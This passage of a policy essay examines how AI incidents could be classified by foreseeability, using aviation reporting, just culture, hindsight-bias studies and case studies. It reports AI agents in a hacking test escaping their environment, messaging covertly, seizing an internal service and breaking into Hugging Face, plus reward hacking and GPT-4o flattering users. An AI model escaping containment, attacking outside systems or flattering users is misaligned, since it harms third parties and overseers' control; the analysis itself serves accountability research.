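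Applying the model to AI requires care for two more reasons. NASA's reports come from individuals, not companies. A confidential channel for individual engineers would be fairly close to the original, but one for OpenAI or the pharmacy would be a new kind of institution. The system also excludes accidents, so it would have suited the tester's warning in March, when nobody had been hurt, but would not have protected a report about the child in hospital.

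### The just-culture test

The FAA's distinction between inadvertent and deliberate violations is a simple version of a broader idea called *just culture*. A just-culture policy protects people who report honest errors, but not people who acted recklessly or intentionally. David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, popularised the usual three-category test in health care in the early 2000s.

Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug. If she picked up the wrong vial because two labels looked alike, she made an honest error, and her hospital should support her and change the labels. If she skipped the barcode scan because the scanner is slow and nobody on the ward uses it, it was a risky habit, or "at-risk behaviour". She chose to skip the scan but didn't see the danger, or thought the shortcut was justified. The hospital should coach her and get a faster scanner. If she saw the scanner's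 alert that the drug was wrong and gave it anyway to finish her shift on time, she was reckless, because she consciously ignored a serious and unjustified risk. In that case, it is appropriate for the hospital to discipline her.

The response to a nurse who skips the scan is supposed to depend on her conduct, so it should be the same whether or not the patient is harmed. NASA's system is less forgiving in this respect, because an accident ends the protection even if the mistake was innocent.

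It is tempting to match these categories to the three classes of AI incident, but the match often fails.

| Just-culture category | Class it resembles | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Malfunction | An engineer forgets to add brand names to the filter. The slip is honest, but a competent developer would have caught it, so the incident is an unmitigated risk. |
| Risky habit | Foreseeable but unmitigated risk | The tester's warning sits in a dead queue. The risk is unmitigated, although nobody took a shortcut. |
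| Recklessness | Deliberate deployment choice | A hospital accepts that its diagnostic system will miss some tumours because its radiologists miss more. The choice is deliberate but sensible. |

The just-culture test is used to judge a person, while the classes describe what an organisation knew and decided. Knowledge and authority often belong to different people. At the pharmacy, the tester who knew about the missing brand names couldn't stop a release, and the release manager, who could, didn't know about them. Each passes the just-culture test easily, yet the pharmacy as a whole released a chatbot with a known fault three times.

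The opposite can happen too. If an engineer secretly disabled the filter to make a new feature look faster, the engineer would be reckless, but a company with good controls might fairly say it had no reason to expect this.

Anyone who wants to apply just culture to an AI company therefore has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. If one employee's knowledge is enough, large companies will routinely look reckless, because some employee has usually given a warning. If only the executives' knowledge counts, executives have a reason not to ask about risks. A reasonable compromise would be to count whatever the person who approved the release would have learned from a working warning system.

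### Proposals for AI

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries, from nuclear power and aviation to pesticides and dams. They found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals need opposite designs. A company won't voluntarily report its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. Regulators generally run the compulsory systems, while voluntary ones tend to work better under an agency that can't punish anyone. Wei and Heim conclude that AI may need more than one system, such as a voluntary one for learning, modelled on aviation's, and another that would let members of the public trigger audits.

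They doubt that AI can copy aviation's approach directly. AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details, and a general-purpose model can cause harm in any industry. The FAA runs some of its reporting programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in AI companies. A regulator that works as closely with AI companies as the FAA does with airlines might also end up serving their interests.

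GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, proposes something closer to the whole aviation package. GovAI, a research organisation, was responding to incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The voluntary investigations that followed produced concrete lessons but left important questions open. The brief recommends that:

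- developers must report near misses, and incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use;
- independent investigators examine the most serious cases;
- the law specifies which data developers must keep;
- governments try out safe harbours, which limit penalties for companies that report early and candidly;
- developers write plans to fix what failed, and somebody checks that they carry them out.

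The company does not have to classify its own incident for any of this, but whoever checks the pharmacy's repair plan would need to know about both the dead queue and the missing brand names.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) disagrees with GovAI about near misses. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that mandatory reports should cover only clearly defined incidents and that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses. It says broad duties would make important reports harder to find and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its members would have to write the mandatory reports, so they have an interest in keeping them few. Reporting thresholds can also be very narrow. GovAI notes that California officials decided the Hugging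 Face break-in fell below theirs.

The Forum is more persuasive about deadlines. If a company has to explain the root cause within days, it will probably guess. Wei and Heim suggest reporting serious incidents in two stages, with a quick notice first and the findings later. A judgement about foreseeability would be even less reliable than a root cause in the first few days, which is a good reason to postpone it too.

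Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and hoped that companies would contribute to shared incident records, but they mostly haven't. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that an honest written account of what went wrong is exactly the evidence a plaintiff's lawyer looks for. He therefore advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. Governments should start by collecting security incidents, where there is more agreement and a longer tradition of sharing.

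This advice is realistic, but following it would leave very little for anyone to judge later. At the pharmacy, the lawyers might write "the filter must recognise brand names" and leave out the unread warning.

Other proposals concern who should receive the facts. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, with an independent agency to investigate root causes. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, has proposed an exchange called SAFE, mainly for AI security incidents. Accascina likes the idea but objects that it has no equivalent of NASA, because the participating organisations would run it and governments would only observe.

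| Proposal | Who receives the facts | When somebody would have to judge foreseeability |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and Heim | Separate systems for learning and accountability | Not in the learning system; perhaps during a regulator's audit |
| GovAI | Governments, and independent investigators in serious cases | Not in the report; possibly when deciding who qualifies for a safe harbour |
| Frontier Model Forum | Authorities for formal reports; other companies and governments for voluntary sharing | At no stage |
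| McGregor | The company's own lawyers and engineers | At no stage |
| Dixon and Frase | Government agencies or other outside bodies, and an independent investigation agency | At no stage; the agency would look for root causes |

### Who deserves a safe harbour

Safe harbours make it difficult to postpone judging fault. Few people would want to protect a company that knowingly endangered children, even if it then filed a prompt, honest report. Excluding recklessness would address this, but somebody would have to decide whether the company was reckless, which is very close to the question that the facts-first approach was supposed to leave for later.

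The pharmacy would be protected in the version with the update error, but probably excluded if its managers had switched the filter off. In the version with the unread warning, its lawyers would argue that everybody made an honest mistake, and the family's lawyers would argue that ignoring a safety warning for months is reckless. The pharmacy would have to guess which side would win before deciding whether to report, and the companies with the most to report would often be the least sure of protection.

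Aviation suggests a partial solution, because it protects the report and the reporter separately. A rule against using reports as evidence can apply to every company, careful or reckless, so nobody has to classify the incident first. Waiving penalties does depend on classification, but a different agency can decide whether to grant a waiver after the report is filed. For AI, protecting the report is easier to defend. The pharmacy could report in all three versions, and the family could still sue and use the managers' memo to prove its case.

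The first kind is also worth less to an AI company than to a pilot. Pilots report partly because doing so can save their licences, and they may face a penalty even if they stay silent. As a reader of Accascina's article pointed out, air traffic controllers can see a plane stray into the wrong area without any report, while an AI developer is often the only one who knows that something went wrong. An AI company that stays silent may never be penalised, so a safe harbour for AI would probably need to come with a duty to report and a real chance of being caught for not reporting.

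Even if a report can't be admitted in court, it can still hurt the company that wrote it. If the report mentions a memo about switching off a filter, lawyers for a family suing the company know which document to demand. The FAA promises not to use a report or any information derived from it, but that promise binds only the FAA. A similar rule for lawsuits could make the memo itself unusable as evidence. That would be very unfair to the family, because a company could keep its most damaging documents out of court by describing them to the government.

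Confidential reports would avoid the problem, and Accascina proposes keeping the reports secret while publishing the lessons. This works well for pilots because there are thousands of them. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so readers could still identify the developer from an anonymous account of AI agents breaking into a well-known platform.

A company that expects a lawsuit may also write less down, as Wei and Heim warn. The approach therefore depends on GovAI's rule about which data developers must keep, although the rule would have to cover warnings and release decisions as well as the AI system's activity.

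Finally, somebody has to make the postponed judgement. The FAA can do it after an aviation incident, but for many AI incidents no agency has that job. The pharmacy might settle with the family within a few months, and then no court would rule on whether it should have tested brand names.

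## Whether the three classes can be told apart

People who judge an AI incident afterwards already know that it ended badly, which makes the harm look more foreseeable than it was. This effect is large enough to move an incident from one class to another.

### Judging after the event

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students an account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who didn't know how the war ended put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average. Students who had read that the British won put it at about 57%. Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended differently, and each group rated the ending it was told as more likely than the uninformed students did.

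In later experiments, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, or to guess how uninformed people would answer. They still gave the reported outcome too high a probability. Anyone who classifies an AI incident has much the same task as the people who had to guess, because they must work out what a competent developer would have expected before the event.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect on a legal question about a city that could pay for a precaution to reduce the risk of a flood. Some participants decided before any flood whether the city should pay. Others read parallel evidence as jurors after a flood and decided whether the city had been negligent not to pay. The standard was a version of the Learned Hand formula, under which the precaution was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. In the first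 group, 24% wanted the precaution, while 57% of the jurors found the city negligent for not taking it.

A third group also judged after the flood, but with a warning about hindsight. The warning made no significant difference. The study was small, so the percentages are rough, but it suggests that warning investigators about hindsight won't achieve much.

Knowing the outcome can affect experts' judgments too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which patients were harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The severity of the injury affected the reviewers' opinion of the care in 15 of the 21 cases. The share of "appropriate" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

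This could distort a whole database. If the father in the online pharmacy case had noticed the wrong dose in time, the filter would have failed in the same way, but reviewers would probably be more willing to call the failure an accident. If the child had died, more of them would see neglect. A database that recorded foreseeability would therefore tend to show more neglect among its worst incidents than among its near misses, even if the companies had all behaved the same way.

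Hindsight mainly blurs the line between a malfunction and an unmitigated risk, where someone has to judge what a competent developer would have expected. The line between an unmitigated risk and a deliberate choice depends more on what people thought and decided. The wording of the managers' memo about switching off the filter is the same whatever happened to the child, but a reader who knows about the injury may find a vague sentence in it more damning.

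### Do annotators agree?

Two people can also disagree about an incident for reasons unrelated to hindsight. Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often annotators agree on the cause of an AI incident or the intent behind it. MIT compares its labelling model favourably with human experts, but those experts may not agree well with each other.

The nearest published figure concerns the severity of harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version of the tool behind MIT's AI Incident Tracker. The tool labels cause and intent, and rates the severity of harm in ten categories, such as physical injury and financial loss. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and some ratings differed by much more. Disagreement was more common in categories that depend on interpreting the reports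 than in those that depend on numbers.

Intent also depends on interpretation, and news reports usually contain less about it than about injuries, so agreement on intent may well be worse. Language models have improved a great deal since Mylius published these results in April 2025, but even a better model can't use evidence that is missing from the reports, such as an unpublished email.

Even a high agreement rate can be misleading when most incidents get the same label. In the early CSETv0 scheme, annotators labelled 72 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and 4 as deliberate or expected. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 58% of incidents, since

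0.72² + 0.24² + 0.04² ≈ 0.58

Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Suppose, for illustration, that real annotators agreed on 75% of incidents. Kappa would be

(0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.4

which is much less impressive than 75%. With so few deliberate cases, two annotators could even disagree about every one of them and still agree on most of the database. Anyone who tests a foreseeability field should therefore publish agreement separately for each class.

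People classifying incidents can agree with each other and still be wrong. If they all follow CSET's rule of treating unclear cases as unintentional, they will agree more often without knowing any more about what the company knew.

Mylius's tool now rates severity from a structured list of harms that leaves out the original reports' commentary, which had contributed to wrong ratings. Investigators could try something similar for foreseeability. They could give reviewers only what was in the company's files on the day of a decision, mixed with files from launches that went well, and ask which risks needed action without saying which launch had hurt somebody. This is probably the best protection against hindsight for ordinary incidents, but it would fail for a famous one because the reviewers would recognise it.

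### One incident with all three classes

The three versions of the pharmacy case are unrealistically tidy, because each has only one main kind of failure. A real incident can easily have several. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's August technical report gives dates for several discoveries and decisions at the company. In late May, an internal team saw cases of unauthorised internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after another alert, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, applied fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July. The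 break-in at Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The table classifies the main contributing factors separately.

| Contributing factor | What people knew or could have known | Likely class | What could change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products | OpenAI had left them off to measure what the models could do | Deliberate choice | Very little, since OpenAI acknowledges the decision |
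| The significance of what the team saw in May was not apparent to the leaders handling the July response | One team had seen similar behaviour | Unmitigated risk | Evidence that somebody senior knew and decided to go on |
| Staff let the test continue after 27 June | Agents were communicating without permission and using an internal service to reach other parts of the network | Unmitigated risk or deliberate choice | The staff's reasons |
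| OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July | Agents had taken over a service, and OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about | Unmitigated risk or deliberate choice | Whether anybody considered that the agents might find another route |
| A service in the test environment had an unknown software flaw | Nobody at OpenAI knew about this flaw | Malfunction | An earlier warning about the flaw |
| Some of the test's tasks may have been impossible | The test's creators had said so, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Unmitigated risk | Evidence that a competent developer would not have connected impossible tasks with cheating |

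The safeguards are the clearest case of a deliberate choice. OpenAI wanted to know the models' full abilities, and a model that refuses to hack would not have revealed them. That reason is sensible, and a reviewer could approve of the choice and still record it as deliberate. OpenAI accepted the risk of running uninhibited models in a closed environment, but nothing in its report suggests that it accepted the risk of a break-in at another company. It would therefore be wrong to call the whole incident deliberate.

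The decision also seems to have mattered a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that running the models with the software and standing instructions of one of its public products could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of its earlier level. This is good evidence about what caused the incident, but not about what OpenAI could have foreseen, because nobody had run the experiments before the incident.

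The unknown flaw is a malfunction, but the lack of a further barrier that would hold if the service failed was probably an unmitigated risk. The test was meant to find out whether models could discover and exploit flaws, and in late June agents had already found a different unknown flaw in the same service. By 7 July, a developer could easily have expected that agents might find another, even without knowing where it was.

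The decision of 27 June is harder to classify, because the public record includes what the staff advised but not why. If they thought the messages were a harmless oddity, they misjudged a risk they should perhaps have recognised. If they saw that the agents might reach outside systems and carried on because they wanted the results, they made a deliberate choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, points out that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

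It is also unclear whose knowledge should count. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that a team had seen the behaviour in May, but adds that neither the message board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July. This resembles the pharmacy's unread warning. If a company is counted as knowing whatever the person who approved the restart would have learned from a working warning system, OpenAI knew about the message board by 7 July, but it may not have known if only the leaders' own knowledge counts.

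### Hindsight in the commentary

The opinion article *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the break-in was not an unforeseeable escape. It argues that investigators should begin with managers' decisions and the environment the company designed, because beginning with the model's behaviour risks "building the company's defense for it". This is a good argument, and the dates in OpenAI's own report support much of it.

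But their timeline also shows how easily later events can affect how we judge an earlier decision. Its entry for 27 June, the day staff let the test continue, describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Those figures come from an outside investigation by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the figures for 8 to 13 July, after OpenAI had wiped the earlier message board. The decision of 27 June looks much worse if readers assume that staff could already see those messages, which the agents had not yet written.

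The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, contains a smaller slip. OpenAI wrote only that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An earlier response might well have prevented the break-in, but it might instead have closed one route and left another open, as the fixes of 5 and 6 July did.

### Classifying factors instead of incidents

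If the Hugging Face incident could have only one label, people would argue about which of its causes mattered most. OpenAI blames the models' behaviour on "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which sounds like a malfunction, while Nguyen and colleagues describe a series of operational failures, which sounds more like neglect. Both descriptions fit some of the facts.

Classifying each contributing factor therefore makes more sense. A rare combination can consist of individually known risks, and a company can usually remove one of them without predicting the combination. OpenAI didn't need to foresee a break-in at Hugging Face to decide that agents should not have days to work on an impossible task.

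Classifying each factor separately also makes it easier to record uncertainty about only some of them. An outsider can be fairly sure that OpenAI chose to leave the safeguards off but unsure how to classify the decision of 27 June. A single label for the whole incident would either omit the uncertainty about June or classify everything as "unclear".

One drawback is that annotators would have to make several judgements per incident instead of one. Pittaras and McGregor found almost four technical causes per incident, not counting organisational ones. People can also divide the same events differently. A critic of OpenAI could list the observation in May, the alert in June and the restart in July as separate failures, while the company's lawyers could call them one breakdown in communication. The number of labels would then depend more on who wrote the list than on what the company did.

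Two rules would limit this problem. First, a factor should get its own entry only if changing it would probably have prevented or reduced the harm, and if somebody could have changed it separately from the other factors. Second, nobody should add up the labels to classify the incident as a whole. A database could still let users search for every incident with at least one unmitigated risk, which would be more useful than a count of incidents judged to be mostly neglect.

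### What the two investigations examined

OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside analysis is 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Together they contain a great deal of information about the agents but much less about the people who were supposed to control them.

OpenAI's account covers events from early May to late July, including the company's response. OpenAI says the account focuses on technical lessons, and that the company is separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing. The account includes the decisions to continue in June and to resume in July, but does not examine how managers weighed them. Forlini notes that it also omits the exact instructions researchers gave the agents.

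The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, had a narrower task. They agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, whether they hid what they did, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the observation in May, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The decision of 27 June fell within the period, but none of the seven questions was about the staff's judgement. The scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs and the effectiveness of the safeguards.

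Within those limits, the investigators had good access. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and took no payment. But they had only six days at the company and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the material. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

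Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that the company chose them and decided what they saw. The choice of questions mattered even more for classifying by foreseeability. An outsider can now read an agent's reasoning when it found login credentials exposed on the internet, but not why the on-call staff let the test continue.

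Neither investigation really examined management decisions, but official inquiries might. Nguyen and colleagues list investigations by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, and that others have asked the company to preserve internal documents. Those documents could settle some of the uncertain entries in the table.

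### Evidence from before the event

Four kinds of evidence from before a decision are especially useful for judging it, and outsiders can easily see only some of them.

| Evidence | Who can see it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier similar incidents | Anyone, if they are in a public database; otherwise mostly the developer | Almost any two incidents are similar if the description is general enough |
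| Internal warnings | The developer's staff; investigators and courts that can demand documents | The warning that came true stands out among many that did not |
| Published research | Anyone | A result in a laboratory may not show that a particular product was dangerous |
| The developer's own risk assessment | The developer and anyone it shows the document to; investigators and courts that can demand it | A company may list every risk in general terms, or leave out an obvious one |

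Software can help find earlier incidents. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that compares the meaning of a new report with the descriptions of known incidents and ranks the closest matches. The study used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The program scored 15 to 25 percentage points higher on the study's measures with full descriptions than with titles alone. The researchers built it to link reports of the same event, so nobody knows yet how well it would find different events with a similar cause. An investigator who used it for that purpose would also have to exclude everything that happened after the decision.

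A person would still have to judge which matches count as similar. For instance, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, mentions a case in which Anthropic's model Claude broke out of a test environment. A simulated user had told it to, and it did not attack any outside company. The case shows that a model can break out, which is a good reason to strengthen the environment, but it is weaker evidence that agents will attack another company without instructions.

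The most relevant earlier incidents may not be in any public database. Similar behaviour had appeared during OpenAI's training runs in May, where only the company could see it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to search training data for such behaviour and measure how often it occurred. That would help them distinguish an isolated case from a pattern that somebody should have noticed.

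Internal warnings are often the strongest evidence, especially if they describe the failure and somebody in authority read them. But investigators also need to know how many similar warnings were false alarms. Suppose on-call staff received 300 alerts a month like the one on 27 June, and 299 were harmless. Letting the test continue would then have been an ordinary decision, even though it turned out badly. If they received only three such alerts a year, the decision would be much harder to defend. An investigator who reads only the alert that preceded the break-in cannot tell which situation the staff faced.

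Reports of warnings are weaker evidence than the warnings themselves. IAPS cites media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to incidents like this one. A dated document confirming the warning could change the classification of several factors, depending on what the warning said and who received it.

Employees may know where such documents are, but they can't always share them. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three former employees say OpenAI fired them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. Nguyen and colleagues call the dismissals "telling", but the dispute does not show what anyone at OpenAI foresaw in June.

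Published research is useful evidence because anyone can read it and its date is usually easy to check. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score, as a long-standing problem that it has studied for a decade. In one well-known example, an agent playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race. Research like this makes it foreseeable that agents will try to cheat on a test, particularly one they can't pass honestly, but it would be a stretch to say that the boat-racing example made a break-in at another company foreseeable. A fair investigator would use the research to judge specific precautions, such as removing impossible tasks or stopping agents that had been stuck for a long time.

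Developers can't read everything, so an obscure paper from the week before a launch should count for little, but a result the developer published itself should count for a lot.

Risk assessments are the best evidence of what a company thought could go wrong. OpenAI says the controls in its test environment were meant to prevent unauthorised outside connections, among other things, so someone there had evidently considered that agents might reach the internet. But this description comes from a report OpenAI wrote after the incident. The original dated assessment would be better evidence, particularly if it included the company's estimate of how likely such a failure was and its plan for responding to one.

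A company should not benefit from leaving a risk out of its assessment. If a competent developer would have listed the risk, it was still foreseeable, though the omission may suggest that nobody deliberately accepted it. Companies can choose how much of an assessment to publish, and regulators may not see the rest unless they open an investigation. Even in Europe, according to Constantin, the reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack.

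## Whether the class of an incident changes the repair

The argument that different incidents need different repairs mixes two claims. The first is that the class predicts the repair, meaning that companies already respond differently to malfunctions and deliberate choices. The second is that recording the class leads to a better repair. Either could be true without the other. A company usually knows what its staff knew, so it could choose a suitable repair without a label in a report. It could also know that it had neglected a risk and still settle for a patch because nobody outside the company knew.

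### Responses in 9,705 news articles

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, studied how people respond to AI incidents. They took 9,705 news articles from three collections, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, and used the language model GPT-5-mini to list the actions each article described. This yielded actions from 6,893 of the articles (71%).

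To sort the actions, Popchanovska and colleagues started from a list by MIT researchers, who had grouped 831 protective measures from 13 published frameworks into 23 types. Much of what the articles described didn't fit, so Popchanovska's team added nine types. The model could give each article up to five labels and assigned about 3.5 on average.

| Types of response | What they cover | Labels |
|---|---|---|
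| MIT's 23 types | Governance and oversight; technical and security controls; operational processes such as testing and monitoring; transparency and accountability | 14,365 (60%) |
| Nine new types | Withdrawing or restricting a system; legal and regulatory action; financial and market measures; denial; investigating the incident; training and support | 9,629 (40%) |

The frameworks list what a careful organisation should do in advance, so they understandably leave out lawsuits and denials. It is more surprising that they also leave out withdrawing the product. Air Canada, for example, suspended its customer chatbot after a dispute that cost it $482 in refunds.

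Many of these responses are not repairs. A lawsuit may lead to a repair, but a denial usually means the company plans none. In an article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, the model labeled both YouTube's apology and its removal of more than 50 channels as actions. Articles also tend to appear soon after an incident, when a company may have switched something off but has rarely changed how it approves releases.

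The researchers checked 300 classified texts by hand and judged accuracy by whether they agreed with each other on the label. Rewording the model's instructions changed each category's share by only 1 to 3%, so the labels are stable, though a model can repeat the same mistake consistently.

The taxonomy by Popchanovska and colleagues classifies only remedies, though they present it as a link between failures and remedies. It has no matching set of failure types, so it can't show whether companies repair malfunctions differently from neglected risks.

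### Three companies compared

Individual cases contain more detail. Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of a failure. For Meta, the main evidence is an internal document that Reuters reviewed and staff messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a lawsuit.

| | Anthropic, August to September 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Meta, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Claude's answers got worse | An update made GPT-4o excessively flattering | Rules for chatbots allowed "sensual" conversations with children |
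| Known beforehand | A related fault, which engineers had worked around | The general risk; some testers also had vague doubts | Safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots |
| Cause the company gave | Three infrastructure bugs | A combination of training changes | Erroneous passages in the rules |
| Immediate repair | Corrected the routing of requests and withdrew faulty code | Changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the old version | Deleted the passages |
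| Later repair | More sensitive tests, including on the live service | Plans to let behaviour problems block a launch | Withdrew AI characters from teenagers and added parental controls |
| Recurrence | Quality fell again in spring 2026, for other reasons | Early signs again failed to stop a risky activity in 2026 | Unclear |
| Likely class | Malfunction | Unmitigated risk | Deliberate choice |

Each company began by undoing something, whatever the class. Their later repairs differ more, but each classification is open to challenge.

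### Anthropic's bugs

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% at its worst. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third affected how Claude chooses its next word, because the software used a shortcut to find the most likely candidates faster and sometimes dropped the best one.

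Engineers had some warning of the word-choice bug, although it looks like a pure malfunction because it came and went depending on conditions such as whether they had debugging tools switched on. In December 2024 they noticed that a likely word sometimes went missing, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had been hiding the deeper bug.

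A critic could say that a competent developer tests especially carefully when removing a safeguard. Anthropic could reply that its standard tests didn't pick up the problem even when users were complaining about it. It is fair to call the bug a malfunction, but the slow response is harder to excuse. Complaints jumped on 29 August, after a routine change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had no clear way to connect the complaints with the change, although a company with millions of users could have expected to need one.

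Anthropic's repairs were mostly the kind that suit a malfunction. It replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also developed more sensitive tests and planned to run them continuously on the live service.

Users complained again the following spring. A senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, "unusable for complex engineering tasks" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. The changes are useful to compare because the company, product and period are the same.

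| Change | Likely class | Time until reversed or fixed | Measures against a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to make the tool faster | Deliberate choice; tests had shown slightly lower intelligence | 34 days | Trial periods, broader tests and gradual release for any change that could make the model less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | Malfunction | 15 days | A better tool for reviewing code; more staff using the public version |
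| An instruction to keep answers short | Malfunction or unmitigated risk | 4 days | Broad tests on each model for every change to these instructions |

The deliberate choice took longest to reverse. Anthropic didn't have to search for the cause, but it still believed in the decision, and it first tried to make the setting easier to find and change. This is one example, but it suggests that an incident's class may affect how soon a company accepts the need for a repair.

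The class of the short-answer instruction depends on which tests were available. Several weeks of testing had found no problem. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. If that test already existed in April, running it would have been an easy precaution, and leaving it out was neglect.

To investigate the deletion bug, Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty code again, with all the surrounding code they needed. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 came out only after the bug had gone live, so this is some evidence that the review tools available at the time would have missed it. It is better evidence than an engineer's recollection because hindsight doesn't affect an older model's review. Other investigators could use the same method.

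The September repairs hadn't prevented this second decline. Anthropic had promised more sensitive tests, yet its tests again failed at first to reproduce what users saw. However, the 2025 bugs were in the systems that run the models, and those systems were unaffected in 2026, so better detection may well have worked where Anthropic installed it.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the training changes that the company suspected of causing this behaviour, which is known as sycophancy. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes probably weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

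OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published principles discouraged it, but no test before launch measured it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI launched anyway because its standard tests looked good and the users who tried the update liked it.

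This was most likely an unmitigated risk. OpenAI knew that models could become sycophantic and had changed its training to please users more, so a test for flattery was an obvious precaution. The company could argue that the incident was a malfunction, since nobody had reported the specific problem. Critics could call it a deliberate choice because managers knew of the testers' doubts and went ahead. The managers did accept a risk that something was wrong with the model's manner, but nothing suggests that they expected and accepted this harm.

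The technical cause is less certain. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that one OpenAI model designer blamed the standing instructions that came with the update, while the head of model behaviour said the company hadn't used "enough nuance" in handling user feedback. These explanations would lead to different technical fixes. OpenAI changed the instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day, which removed the danger without establishing which explanation was correct.

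The most interesting repair was to the launch decision. OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the numbers looked good. This changes how the organisation makes decisions, which is the deepest of the four levels of remediation. OpenAI could see the need for this change without first classifying the incident, because its account covered the testers' doubts as well as the training signals.

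OpenAI published these promises a week after the launch, so they show what it intended to do. The Hugging Face break-in in 2026 suggests the underlying weakness may have persisted, since OpenAI again went ahead despite early signs of trouble. But the break-in happened during an internal test, and the 2025 promises were about launches.

### Meta's chatbot rules

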